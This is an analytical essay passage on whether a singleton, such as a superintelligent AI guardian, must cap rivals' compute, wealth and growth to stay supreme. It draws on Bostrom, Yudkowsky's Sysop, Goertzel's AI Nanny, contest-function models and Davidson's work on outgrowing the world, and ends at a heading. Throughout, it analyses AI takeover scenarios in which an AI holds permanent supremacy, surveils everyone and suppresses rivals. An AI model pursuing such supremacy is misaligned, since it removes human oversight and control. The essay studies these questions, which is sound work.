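# Whether preventing rival powers forces a singleton to cap compute, wealth and capability growth

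## The argument that lasting supremacy requires limits on others' growth

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) describes a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at its highest level. In his account, the agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, internal or external, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

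The concept is wider than world government. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than people at almost any intellectual task) that nothing else could threaten or thwart. Bostrom also counts a moral code that spreads to everyone because its followers favour one another. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach. The main attraction is that any singleton could solve global coordination problems. It could end an arms race that no participant dares to leave, or prevent a scramble for space that uses up the resources the colonists want. The main danger, on Bostrom's account, is that a singleton that goes bad has no neighbours that can overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants, as a state does.

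One response to the danger is to want a minimal singleton, which would use its supremacy for a short list of functions and leave everything else alone. Bostrom remarks that a superintelligent singleton could be almost undetectable in daily life, "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" that guarantees security or carries out a few other minimal tasks of government. He thinks it a mistake to assume that it would share the habits of large bureaucracies, such as expanding their own powers. In the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), Sebastian Hagen reduced the list to one instruction: "let human development continue normally, except for blocking existential catastrophes". When another participant proposed a singleton that could hold back evolutionary pressures and do nothing else,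 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that he was not even sure what that would mean. His doubt is reasonable, because a singleton that can permanently hold back a pressure already has a great deal of power, including the power to overrule everyone who profits from that pressure.

The most discussed route to a singleton is a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom's book defines this as a lead in "technological and other advantages" large enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, published in 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI). A singleton is a world order, so an actor could have this advantage and never establish one. One member of the reading group suggested that the United States may have had such an advantage in 1945, if it had been willing to attack Soviet cities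 with its few atomic bombs and keep making more. Another doubted this, since the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted four years. The EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* says that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require a position that no present or future attack could break.

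### The premises

The objection to the minimal singleton arises from that last requirement. It concerns rivals, meaning any state, firm, group or AI system that could come to threaten the singleton's supremacy.

1. A singleton has to stay supreme permanently. An order that a rival can overturn after a century was only a dominant power.
2. Supremacy is relative. What counts is how much stronger the singleton is than its strongest rival or coalition of rivals, and its own strength in isolation settles nothing.
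3. Wealth, compute (computing power for AI) and technology can be turned into military, political or AI capability. Call this conversion.
4. If nobody hinders growth, rivals will eventually close any gap.
5. So the singleton has to impose a growth cap: a limit on how much wealth, compute or technology others may accumulate in general, whatever they use it for.
6. A growth cap reaches deep into the economy, into what people may invest in, research and trade. A singleton that enforces one is no longer minimal.

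The physicist Max Tegmark described a very similar case in his book *Life 3.0*, which Conn (2017) summarises in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* under the name "Gatekeeper". People build a superintelligent AI whose goal is to interfere "as little as necessary" to prevent the creation of another superintelligence. Robots slightly less intelligent than humans abound and human-machine cyborgs exist, but this one prohibition leaves technological progress "forever stymied".

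None of the premises is absurd, but some are weaker than others. The premise of permanence nearly follows from the definition. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. However, at least one proposal below calls for a guardian that serves only a fixed term. A term limit shortens the period in which the singleton must suppress rivals, but it doesn't reduce the pressure to do so during that period.

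Wealth converts into power less reliably than the numbered list suggests. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was considerably more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start seizing the world's resources without serious repercussions. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do. It argues that, of the possible developers, a private company is the least likely to become a de facto world government, because the state above it starts with far more hard power and can take it over.

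Poor groups can also be strong. Diego Caleiro observed in the reading group that a project needs no majority of world output if it controls the right fraction, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel goes further in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), arguing that as technology advances, people can cause more and more destruction with less money, education and intelligence. This is a problem for advocates of minimal government and also for the growth cap. If a small, poor group can become a rival, a ceiling on wealth will not stop it, and the singleton will bear all the drawbacks of the cap while remaining exposed.

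Some measures interfere with the conversion of growth into power without limiting growth itself. Forethought's note on world government recommends that the countries in a joint AGI project hold fixed voting weights. After AGI, a country could multiply its population very fast with digital citizens or children raised by robots, and under one person, one vote, the country whose population grew fastest could seize power. Fixed weights would let every country grow as it likes without gaining votes. Forethought acknowledges that the weights could end up wildly out of proportion to the populations they represent.

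The claim that the gap always closes depends on followers growing faster than leaders. Suppose a singleton has L times the resources of its strongest rival and is safe as long as the ratio stays above k. If the rival's resources grow at an annual rate r and the singleton's at a slower rate s, both compounding continuously, the singleton stays safe for ln(L/k)/(r − s) years. A singleton that starts with a hundredfold lead, needs a tenfold one and grows two percentage points a year more slowly than its rival has about 115 years. If it starts with a millionfold lead, it has about 575. Making the initial lead ten thousand times larger only makes the safe period five times longer, so a head start alone is a poor basis for permanent supremacy. But if the two grow at the same rate, the ratio stays constant and the claim is false.

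The usual argument that lasting supremacy requires limits on others' growth rests on diffusion, the spread of technology from the leader to others by trade, copying, theft or independent discovery. Copying is cheaper than inventing. A RAND report on early leads in AGI describes a split among observers. Some expect rivals to invest and imitate until early advantages erode, and are uncertain only about how long that will take. Others think a leader could entrench itself for good. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls a view of this second sort the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect that once AI systems carry out AI research themselves, any gap can only widen. They also think the leader could use its advantage to stop all other AI programmes, by threat or by force. These two claims are in some tension, because a leader whose advantage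 can only grow has less need to shut anybody down, unless a rival with a much weaker system could still do serious harm.

### Three ways to break the argument

Outgrowing means keeping a lead by growing faster than others, without limiting their growth. A leader that relies on it denies that the gap closes, and by the arithmetic above it only has to match its rivals' growth rate to be right. But by default, diffusion helps rivals catch up. In its piece on outgrowing, Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to prevent diffusion, which would include blocking many of its own companies' sales abroad. A leader that did this would be limiting what others can get, which outgrowing was supposed to make unnecessary.

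Another reply is that the singleton need not limit wealth itself, even though gaps close and wealth can be converted into power. It could instead set capability thresholds, fixed lines that forbid specific dangerous abilities or activities and leave growth below them free. The idea is that wealth becomes power through a few recognisable steps, which the singleton can guard. Bostrom leans this way in his note, where he writes that an agency with a decisive technological lead could prevent others from catching up, "especially in technological areas essential for its security". The word "especially" leaves room for broader suppression, but a leader who took the sentence as a guide would start with a list of technologies rather than with national income.

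How much freedom a threshold leaves depends on what it forbids. A ban on one kind of weapon affects little of the economy. The Gatekeeper's ban would limit growth almost as much as a cap, even though it forbids only new superintelligence, because a new superintelligence would presumably have been the source of most later technology. Goertzel also doubts that "fine-grained relinquishment", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's phrase for giving up selected technologies, could be enforced without a powerful AI to police it. Regulators are slow, and the means of destruction keep getting cheaper. The singleton also needs enough warning, which depends on breakout time, the time a rival would take to get from permitted activity to the forbidden capability once it decided to.

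The last reply is that defence may have the advantage, so that protecting something takes fewer resources than attacking it successfully. A singleton with twice its rival's resources might then be about as safe as one with a thousand times as much, and could let its lead shrink. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) considers this possibility but is not reassured. He notes that offence considerably outran defence during the twentieth century and that no existing shield withstands a direct nuclear hit. At the limit of achievable technology, he writes, "It could go either way."

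He then points out that a complete victory for defence would also allow atrocities. In his example, communities of uploaded minds (minds that run on computers) live behind impenetrable walls, and the rulers of one community create and torture trillions of victims while nobody outside can intervene. Perfect defence would therefore secure the first of Bostrom's two powers, the singleton's ability to protect its own existence, but weaken the second, because the singleton could not control what happens behind other people's walls. A singleton could accept this if its only function were to stop attacks, but not if it also had to prevent atrocities.

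### The sysop and the AI Nanny

Yudkowsky's own answer was what he called the Sysop Scenario, after the system operator of a computer network. In it, a "Friendly" AI, one with reliably benevolent goals, becomes the single underlying operating system for the Solar System and later for all of human space. He reasoned that if every new superintelligence founds an independent community, most of them may be harmless, but eventually one will be an aggressor and swallow everyone who is not already behind impregnable defences. He compared this to going through a deck of cards until the ace of spades turns up.

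The sysop would do very little about other people's technology. A person could do anything with the matter they controlled, but if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house, they would get an "illegal operation" error. Everyone alive at the start could take an equal share of the Solar System, then one six-billionth, or stay behind on Earth. The one rule that does limit growth is that anyone who creates a new citizen might have to give them enough matter, energy and computing power to live on. Yudkowsky offers this rule to stop people from copying themselves into poverty, not to keep the sysop safe.

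The sysop can tolerate others' growth partly because it lies beneath all the matter in its domain, so every attempt to turn wealth into a weapon has to pass through it. It also keeps its lead by growing. Yudkowsky sees no good reason for such an AI not to "race at maximum speed" to superintelligence and to the greatest material power it can obtain, provided that power corrupts only humans. Because the sysop outgrows everybody and also enforces capability thresholds, it doesn't need to cap growth. It does need total access to its domain, even though it prohibits very little. Even on an Earth that people had set aside for those who refuse advanced technology, the sysop would keep a presence, partly to make sure that nobody creates an AI on a home computer in order to torment it.

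People disagreed from the start about whether that combination is tolerable. In a mailing-list post, *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, Yudkowsky (2001) argued that a superintelligence with no wish to boss anyone around is as solid a safeguard as making interference physically impossible. Bone (2001), in *Re: Sysop yet again*, objected that safety always trades off against liberty, and said one of his biggest fears about accelerating technology was that security concerns would override progress. In the post on politics, Yudkowsky called the scenario a prediction, not a decision, and allowed that unrestricted technology for everyone might turn out to threaten nobody, for reasons no one could yet see. In an earlier post, *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001), he expected that a Friendly superintelligence would notice if the arrangement was unnecessary and, in that case, never adopt it.

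Goertzel's AI Nanny is more modest but much more restrictive. He imagines an AI about as far above humans as humans are above apes, connected to worldwide surveillance systems and in control of a huge force of robots. Its purpose is to hold off the Singularity, the runaway technological change that superhuman intelligence might start, until people have worked out what kind they want. Its built-in goals include preventing technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. It also has a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own general intelligence.

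Those two goals together produce almost exactly the situation that the objection describes. What counts as a threat to the nanny depends on how capable the nanny is, and its capability stays roughly fixed, so more and more of human science becomes a threat as it advances. When a critic asked how the nanny would recognise a technology smarter than itself, Goertzel compared the nanny to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. That comparison holds only as long as humans remain far less capable than the nanny, so the nanny has to keep them that way.

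Yet even the nanny does not cap wealth. Its goals include ending the practical scarcity of food, water, housing and computers, so the people under it would be rich and well equipped but forbidden to build certain things. People with plentiful computers are closer to being able to build a dangerous AI, which makes the policing harder and helps explain why the design needs so much surveillance. Goertzel himself calls the idea odious. He regards a permanent or very long constraint on new technology as undesirable, and has the nanny hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. If the hard problems were still unsolved by then, he says, one obvious possibility would be to relaunch the nanny for another couple of hundred years. The abstract of his later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, mentions a version that holds off the Singularity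 forever.

The two designs suggest that how much a guardian must limit others' growth depends largely on how fast it grows itself. A guardian that stops improving has to cap everyone else's capabilities below its own. If it keeps improving, it can allow its subjects more growth, but they then have to trust a system that becomes harder for them to understand every year.

### Rivals inside and outside the domain

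Both proposals deal mainly with rivals inside the singleton's domain, people and machines that it can inspect, tax and interrupt. Bostrom's definition also covers external threats, and the same tools mostly fail against these because a singleton cannot enforce a capability threshold in a place it cannot reach. If it faces a civilisation around another star, it can only grow and defend itself, or get to the contested resources first. When a critic on a mailing list asked how the sysop would guard against self-replicating machines from outside, Yudkowsky (2000) replied in *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin* that "Solar Defense is the Sysop's problem" and that he did not see why it was more urgent for a sysop than in any other future. That may be fair for a guardian at the limit of technology, but the problem is more urgent for one that restricts its own economy, because a growth cap that makes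 it safer at home may leave it weaker against outsiders not bound by it.

An internal rival can become an external one by leaving, so a singleton that is lenient at home may have to strictly control who leaves. Forethought's note on world government says that a first superintelligence project might be able to seize control of space resources and block other actors from doing the same. Those actors could then grow only within what they already had, which would in effect cap their growth even if the project never interfered with any business on Earth.

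The cases that follow can test how readily a rival's wealth turned into power, and whether a dominant power had to hold down growth in general, or only particular capabilities, to stay ahead. None of the powers in these cases was a singleton, and no case can test the whole argument.

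## Relative and absolute leads between two AI developers

The formula for how long a head start lasts was based on the assumption that a singleton is safe while it has some fixed multiple of its rival's resources, but a ratio may be the wrong measure. Suppose the leading AI developer has 100 units of compute, its rival has 1, and their compute budgets grow at different rates. How long the leader stays safe depends on how compute determines which developer would win, and reasonable assumptions about this give answers more than a century apart.

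Economists model such struggles with a contest function, a formula that calculates each side's chance of winning from the resources both sides commit. They apply it to wars, lawsuits, election campaigns and lobbying. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two main families, one based on the ratio of the two sides' resources and one on the difference between them. Neither covers a rival that can do irreparable harm once its resources pass some fixed level, however many the leader has.

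### When the ratio decides

In a ratio contest, the leader's chance of winning is

R1^m / (R1^m + R2^m)

where R1 and R2 are the resources that the leader and the rival commit, and m measures how decisive an advantage is. With m = 1, a hundredfold lead gives the leader a 99 percent chance. As m becomes very large, the bigger side wins for certain, which is what Frederick Lanchester's classic equations of combat assume. Multiplying both sides' resources by the same number changes nothing, as Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya note in *Contest Functions*. If both developers grow at 3 percent a year, the leader's chance therefore stays at 99 percent without any growth cap.

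If the leader grows at 3 percent and the rival at 6, they reach parity in about 160 years, but if the leader wants at least a 95 percent chance of winning, its lead becomes too small well before that. With m = 1 it needs nineteen times the rival's resources, which it has for about 58 years. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, estimated m from battle records and got about 0.70 for seventeenth-century Europe and 3.42 for the Second World War. The leader's safe period would be 14 years with the lower value and 130 with the higher. Nobody knows m for a struggle between AI developers, and estimates based on counts of soldiers are a poor guide to it.

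A singleton also has to win every contest, so a 99 percent chance of winning each one may not keep it in power. If the rival could make one independent attempt a year, a leader with a constant hundredfold lead and m = 1 would have about an even chance of losing by year 70, and it would eventually lose. Growing as fast as the rival would therefore not be enough, and the leader would have to keep widening the ratio or make challenges rare. With m = 3.42 the problem mostly disappears, because a leader with the same lead would lose about one contest in seven million.

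### When the difference decides

In a difference contest, the leader's chance is

1 / (1 + exp(−k(R1 − R2)))

where k again measures decisiveness (it has nothing to do with the safety ratio k in the earlier formula). Adding the same amount to both sides' resources now changes nothing, while multiplying both by the same number helps whoever is ahead. If both developers grow at 3 percent, the gap between them widens every year. With k = 0.04, a value from Hirshleifer's worked examples, a leader that faced one contest a year for ever would have only about a 13 percent chance of ever losing.

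The leader can even grow more slowly than its rival for a long time. The table shows both contests with the leader growing at 3 percent and the rival at 6 percent.

| Year | Leader | Rival | Gap | Leader's chance, ratio contest (m = 1) | Leader's chance, difference contest (k = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 99 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 438 | 18 | 420 | 96% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 1,922 | 339 | 1,583 | 85% | almost 100% |
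| 137 | 5,737 | 2,930 | 2,807 | 66% | almost 100% |
| 160 | 11,323 | 11,193 | 130 | 50% | 99% |

The gap widens for about 137 years and then closes over the next 24, so a leader that judged its safety by the gap alone would feel safest about 24 years before losing its lead.

It is hard to believe in a difference contest with a fixed k over such a long period. Hwang asks whether one extra fighter matters as much when 1,001 face 1,000 as when two face one. The difference formula implies that it does. In his data on 315 seventeenth-century battles, the ratio formula fitted somewhat better, correctly predicting 67.6 percent of outcomes against 65.4 percent, and he draws only a tentative conclusion from this. (His data for the Second World War recorded only ratios of combat power, so he could not compare the two formulas there.)

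Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited fights under nearly ideal conditions, with an undifferentiated battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He thought the difference form suited fights with refuges, poor information and a victor who gets tired or distracted. Under the difference form, even a side that commits nothing has some chance of winning, about 2 percent against an opponent that commits 100 units if k is 0.04. An AI developer that can hide a data centre or copy its model to another country looks more like a fighter with a refuge.

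Hirshleifer's analysis also bears on whether rivals would convert their wealth into power. In a ratio contest, no side ever gives up completely. If one did, the other could win with a token effort, and the first side would then gain by committing something. In a difference contest, a side that values the prize much less may rationally submit. In one of his examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side commits about 66 units, while the second commits nothing and still keeps about 7 percent of the prize. If a singleton's rivals reasoned this way, it could leave their wealth alone, at least until one of them began to care more about winning.

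The two formulas are closely related, because a difference contest in the logarithm of resources is exactly a ratio contest in the resources themselves. It therefore matters a great deal which quantity a difference formula compares. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard with a difference formula in which a given advantage counts for less when the technology is more uncertain. The advantage in this formula is in capability, not compute. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, a constant advantage in capability requires a constant ratio of compute, so the contest again depends on the ratio of the developers' compute.

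### Where a follower's speed comes from

The assumption that a rival grows at 6 percent for 160 years while the leader grows at only 3 percent is a strong one, especially if much of the rival's speed comes from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) splits a follower's progress into its own research and diffusion from the leader. In the simplest version, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount a each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the capability gap, so diffusion slows as the gap narrows. If the leader advances at a steady speed v that is at least a, the gap settles towards (v − a)/δ and the follower never overtakes. To avoid being overtaken, the leader only has to keep pace with the follower's own research, which may be much slower than the follower's total progress.

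How much slower depends on the calibration, and Gan takes the main targets from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the follower is six months behind and initially gets about 81 percent of its progress from diffusion. If the leader stopped altogether, the follower would need 12 months to catch up because it would have less and less to copy. A follower with as much compute as the leader, also six months behind, would need only 4.4 months.

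In the model, a leader can also keep its capability gap while its lead in time shrinks. Suppose both sides stop improving their AI but keep installing chips, so that compute doubles every six months. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumed a year into the pause, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. This is a problem for capability thresholds, because the compute growth they permit shortens the breakout time.

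### When a fixed level decides

Suppose that a rival can do irreparable harm once it has 50 units of compute, perhaps because it can then design a weapon against which nobody has a defence. A rival that starts with 1 unit and grows at 3 percent a year reaches 50 in about 132 years. At 30 percent, it takes about 15 years. The leader's own compute does not affect these dates. In the earlier example, where the rival grows at 6 percent, it reaches 50 units after about 67 years, when the leader still has more than fourteen times as much.

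A large lead might still help in other ways. The leader could deter the rival, or use its extra resources to find the rival in time or build a defence, but the lead doesn't guarantee any of these. Deterrence also doesn't prevent accidents or stop someone who doesn't care about retaliation.

### Whether more compute keeps buying a lead

The comparison so far measures the developers by their compute, but what they can do with it is what matters. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) asked how far a developer with a small, constant budget falls behind one whose spending grows exponentially. They call the models made on the small budget "meek". They measured performance by loss, which is higher when a model predicts text worse and falls towards a floor as compute rises. Both developers benefit from better hardware (a factor of 1.4 a year) and better algorithms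 (2.8 a year), but only the one with the growing budget spends more, by a factor of about 3.6 a year.

In this model, the frontier developer's advantage grows at first and then shrinks towards zero. It peaks a little over three years after the small budget was the state of the art, or after about ten years on an older estimate of how loss falls with compute. Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large advantage a "governance window", when regulators have only a few developers to deal with. Their evidence from real models was limited. On a difficult knowledge test, models that were cheap to run had been closing in on the best models overall, but a comparison of small and large models was inconclusive, with weak signs that the gap was constant or growing.

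A year later, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a team that includes all three of the earlier authors, showed how much this result depends on the choice of measure. They consider any measure of performance P(C) that is a differentiable function of compute C and never falls as compute rises. One developer's effective compute, which counts gains from better algorithms as if they were extra compute, multiplies by a every period. The other's multiplies by a larger factor b. The measure is "meek" if

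P(b^t·C0) − P(a^t·C0) → 0 as t grows

for every b > a > 1 and every starting amount C0. Otherwise it is "mighty".

If the measure has an upper bound, it is always meek. Even though the two developers' compute diverges exponentially, both approach the same bound, and the faster one only gets near it sooner.

A measure P(C) without an upper bound is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, meaning that P(C)/log log C tends to zero. When two developers' compute grows exponentially, its logarithm is close to t·log b for one and t·log a for the other, so the ratio of these logarithms approaches log b/log a. A second logarithm turns that constant ratio into a constant difference. The gap in log log C therefore neither closes nor widens, and any measure that keeps growing at least that fast preserves a gap. Even log log C grows extremely slowly. With natural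 logarithms, it is about 4.1 at 10^26 operations, and squaring the number of operations raises it to only 4.8.

The theorem for unbounded measures requires that the slope of P, plotted against log log C, eventually stop switching between rising and falling. Without this regularity condition, a measure could grow slowly enough on average to pass the test but still rise in rare, full-size jumps. After each jump, the leader would again be a whole step ahead for a while.

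If two developers start with compute budgets of 1, and one doubles its budget each period while the other quadruples it, the gap between them depends on how it is measured. On the bounded measure 1 − C^(−0.1), where C is compute, the gap peaks at 0.25 after 10 periods and falls to 0.03 after 50. On the unbounded measure log2 C, the gap is 10 after 10 periods and 50 after 50. After 50 periods the richer developer has about a million billion times as much compute, and whether this matters depends on what people want the compute for.

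Fogelson and colleagues use chess as an example. Chess engines may keep improving with more compute for a very long time, but a cheap smartphone can already beat a world champion. Phones have therefore almost reached the maximum win rate against humans, even though playing strength may have no limit. In the standard model of games, a player's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths, and research on several board games shows that strength rises as a power of training compute. Together, these give the ratio contest, with m as the power. An engine playing another engine is in a ratio contest, where a growing compute advantage keeps raising its chance of winning, while an engine playing a human only needs to pass a fixed level. A singleton may have to worry about both, because its own AI might defeat any rival AI in a direct struggle while the rival's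 AI might still be more than good enough to harm ordinary people.

Fogelson and colleagues then use one set of task data to measure the lead in two ways. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (by the time it takes people) that the model completes half the time. Fogelson and colleagues assume that the frontier developer follows METR's trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months, and that a developer with a fixed budget progresses at 55 percent of that speed from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. With their constants, the frontier developer's horizon at the start of 2030 is about 320 hours and the other developer's is about 8 hours, and the gap keeps widening. But on tasks that take a person one hour, the frontier developer then succeeds 99 percent of the time and the other 86 percent. The gap in success rates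 peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026 and falls below one point by 2036. Fogelson and colleagues call these stylised estimates, not forecasts.

Which reading matters depends on the danger. If someone could cause a disaster with a few hours of skilled work, the success rate on short tasks is the relevant measure, and poorer developers will catch up on it. If the danger comes from projects that would take people decades, the frontier developer keeps its lead.

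The paper also mentions several limits, some of which favour the leader. Rewards may be positional, so that a tiny advantage wins everything, as when a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest. Two developers can then converge on every bounded test while the richer one still wins every contract. Gundlach and colleagues had already warned that in adversarial settings a very small difference in loss might correspond to a large difference in who wins. Another limit is the assumption that better algorithms reach everyone. A leader that keeps its algorithms secret slows the others down, although they still catch up on bounded measures as long as some shared progress continues. Convergence can also be slow. The gap on a bounded measure usually grows before it shrinks, and a leader might do something irreversible in the meantime.

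### What survives of the objection

If a contest depends on the ratio of the two sides' resources, the objection holds only in two cases. The singleton has to restrain rivals if their resources keep growing faster than its own, or if it faces so many challenges that it would eventually lose one even at a constant ratio. Otherwise it can stay ahead by outgrowing them, assuming a whole economy could do that. The leader benefits if the measure of capability is unbounded, because its extra compute then never stops being useful.

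The argument for a cap is weakest when the outcome depends on the absolute difference between the two developers. If both grow at the same rate, the gap widens and the leader becomes safer. Even a rival that grows twice as fast may take more than a century to become a threat. But the argument regains its strength near the end of that period, when the gap begins to close quickly. This happens much earlier if the relevant difference is in capability and capability rises only with the logarithm of compute.

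If a rival becomes harmful at a fixed level of capability, the objection is right that the singleton can't stay safe through a head start or faster growth. Somebody has to stop the rival from reaching that level or build a defence that makes reaching it harmless. This doesn't mean the singleton has to cap growth in general, and a cap on hardware might not work. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that where performance has a ceiling, compute controls (such as American limits on chip exports) only delay a rival that still benefits from better hardware and algorithms. If algorithms become 2.8 times more efficient each year, as both papers assume, a rival with a fixed stock of chips still goes from 1 unit of effective compute to 50 in under four years. To hold the rival at 1 unit, the singleton would have to take away almost two thirds of the rival's remaining chips every year or keep it from learning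 about better algorithms.

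## Whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country can outgrow the rest of the world only if its whole economy can keep its lead. In a piece for Forethought, the researcher Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anybody. He considers only the economics, not whether other countries would use force to stop that country.

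### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history, countries' output has grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. The American economy is now about eight times the size of the British one, and if both grew at the same rate, that ratio would be unchanged a century from now.

Davidson thinks AGI could change this. A country that gets richer today can build more factories, but it can't quickly produce more workers. With AGI and capable robots it could, and the extra workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Growth would then get faster and faster. (He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed growth up much.) He models this with the formula

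Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

where Y0 is an economy's starting size, t is time in years and k sets the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is k times the economy's current size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table follows two economies with starting sizes of 2 and 1, with k = 0.01 and no trade or copying between them.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
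|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.3% | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 1.7% | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2% | 51 |

Most of the divergence happens in the last few years before year 50, when the formula makes the larger economy's output infinite. The formula can therefore only apply until some limit slows growth.

The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, 50 years later. The delay stays constant, but the ratio between their outputs rises as growth accelerates. In Davidson's own example, a leader with 50 percent more output than its follower is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 percent. If output eventually doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large.

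### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson first considers the objection that countries trade. Countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so the largest trading bloc outgrows the rest. The United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading while everyone else continued, the others would outgrow it. Davidson accepts this and concludes that the leader, alone or with its bloc, has to start with more than half of world output. It could then refuse to trade and still outgrow the rest, which would also let it hold out for terms of trade that preserve its lead.

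Davidson thinks a leading country could plausibly outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 percent to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900, a period that includes its industrial revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would be about 70 percent. The same calculation for China gives two thirds. The comparison favors his conclusion, since Britain's rise took four centuries and never brought it near half of world output. Davidson adds that the United States and its allies already produce a majority. By his figures, though, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 percent, and without Australia they would fall below half.

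The second objection is that no country is self-sufficient. To make advanced chips without foreign help, the United States would have to rediscover everything that ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, has learned. Davidson replies that a leader with more than half of world output could withstand the loss of trade. If a sudden break in trade cut every country's output by two thirds, their shares of world output would stay the same, and an economy that doubles every year would soon recover. He thinks a gradual separation is more likely, in which the leader's growth slows but its output never falls.

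This reply holds only if the damage is evenly spread. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of world output and loses two thirds of it, while the others, who still trade with one another and still have ASML, lose only half of theirs. The two sides would then have equal output, and the leader would have given up its majority.

### Diffusion and later splits

Davidson takes diffusion more seriously than the other objections. Copying helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century, and AI may be especially easy to copy. OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, included a graph of how performance improved with the computing power spent on each answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Customers who buy access to a model can also train their own models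 on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

The leader would also have strong reasons to sell AI labour abroad, because it is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and human workers, and most of these are in other countries. Davidson imagines American AI systems teaching German workers to build advanced robots with existing German machines. Those robots, and the next generation they build, would then be in Germany. Both companies would gain from the deal, but the rest of the world would also learn from it without paying. A government that wanted to outgrow everyone would have to ban many of these sales, which would make its country poorer but give it a larger share of the world economy. Davidson doubts that the United States would choose this by default, because its companies compete with one another and many Americans would find the policy repugnant.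 He finds it easier to imagine a small group choosing it after seizing power in a coup, or an alliance of democracies choosing it to outgrow authoritarian states.

The last objection Davidson considers is about precedent. If 51 of 100 equally rich people form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson offers several replies and finds two especially convincing. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop one part of the economy from splitting off. The second reply matters for a minimal singleton because a government that prevents such splits has to control whom its citizens trade with, at least when the richer half wants to leave the poorer half behind.

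Davidson tentatively concludes that outgrowing the world would take a concerted effort, mainly because of diffusion. He is unsure how hard diffusion would be to block, or whether any country would try.

### Withholding discoveries and suppressing other people's

Blocking diffusion limits what others can get, but keeping a discovery to yourself seems different from stopping someone else from making it.

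The distinction between withholding technology and capping growth has some merit. If a country invents a new kind of robot and keeps it secret, other countries are no worse off than if it had never invented it. They can still do their own research and get as rich as it makes them, whereas a growth cap would limit them however good their research was. Withholding also protects the leader less than a cap would, because a leader that only withholds has to accept a shrinking lead if a follower's research becomes faster than its own.

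The distinction is harder to maintain in practice. Most discoveries belong to companies, universities and individual researchers, so a government would have to restrict what they publish and sell, and perhaps where they work. If other countries had contributed to the technology, it would also need them to keep the same secrets. If followers have built their industries around the leader's products, cutting them off leaves them worse off, even though the leader has taken nothing that belonged to them.

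Withholding technology is also harder for a singleton to defend. A country can argue that it owes foreigners less than it owes its own citizens, but a singleton governs everyone, so it would be withholding technology from its own subjects. A singleton that withheld a cheap source of energy only to stay ahead would be hard to call minimal, even if it let its subjects look for the same source themselves.

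A narrower policy might do less harm. Davidson asks whether American companies could tell their AI systems not to help foreign firms copy new technologies. Foreign customers could then buy energy or medicine without learning how to make it. This would limit copying more than consumption, but customers would depend on the leading country, and they could still study whatever they bought.

### Whether a lead in AI would slow diffusion

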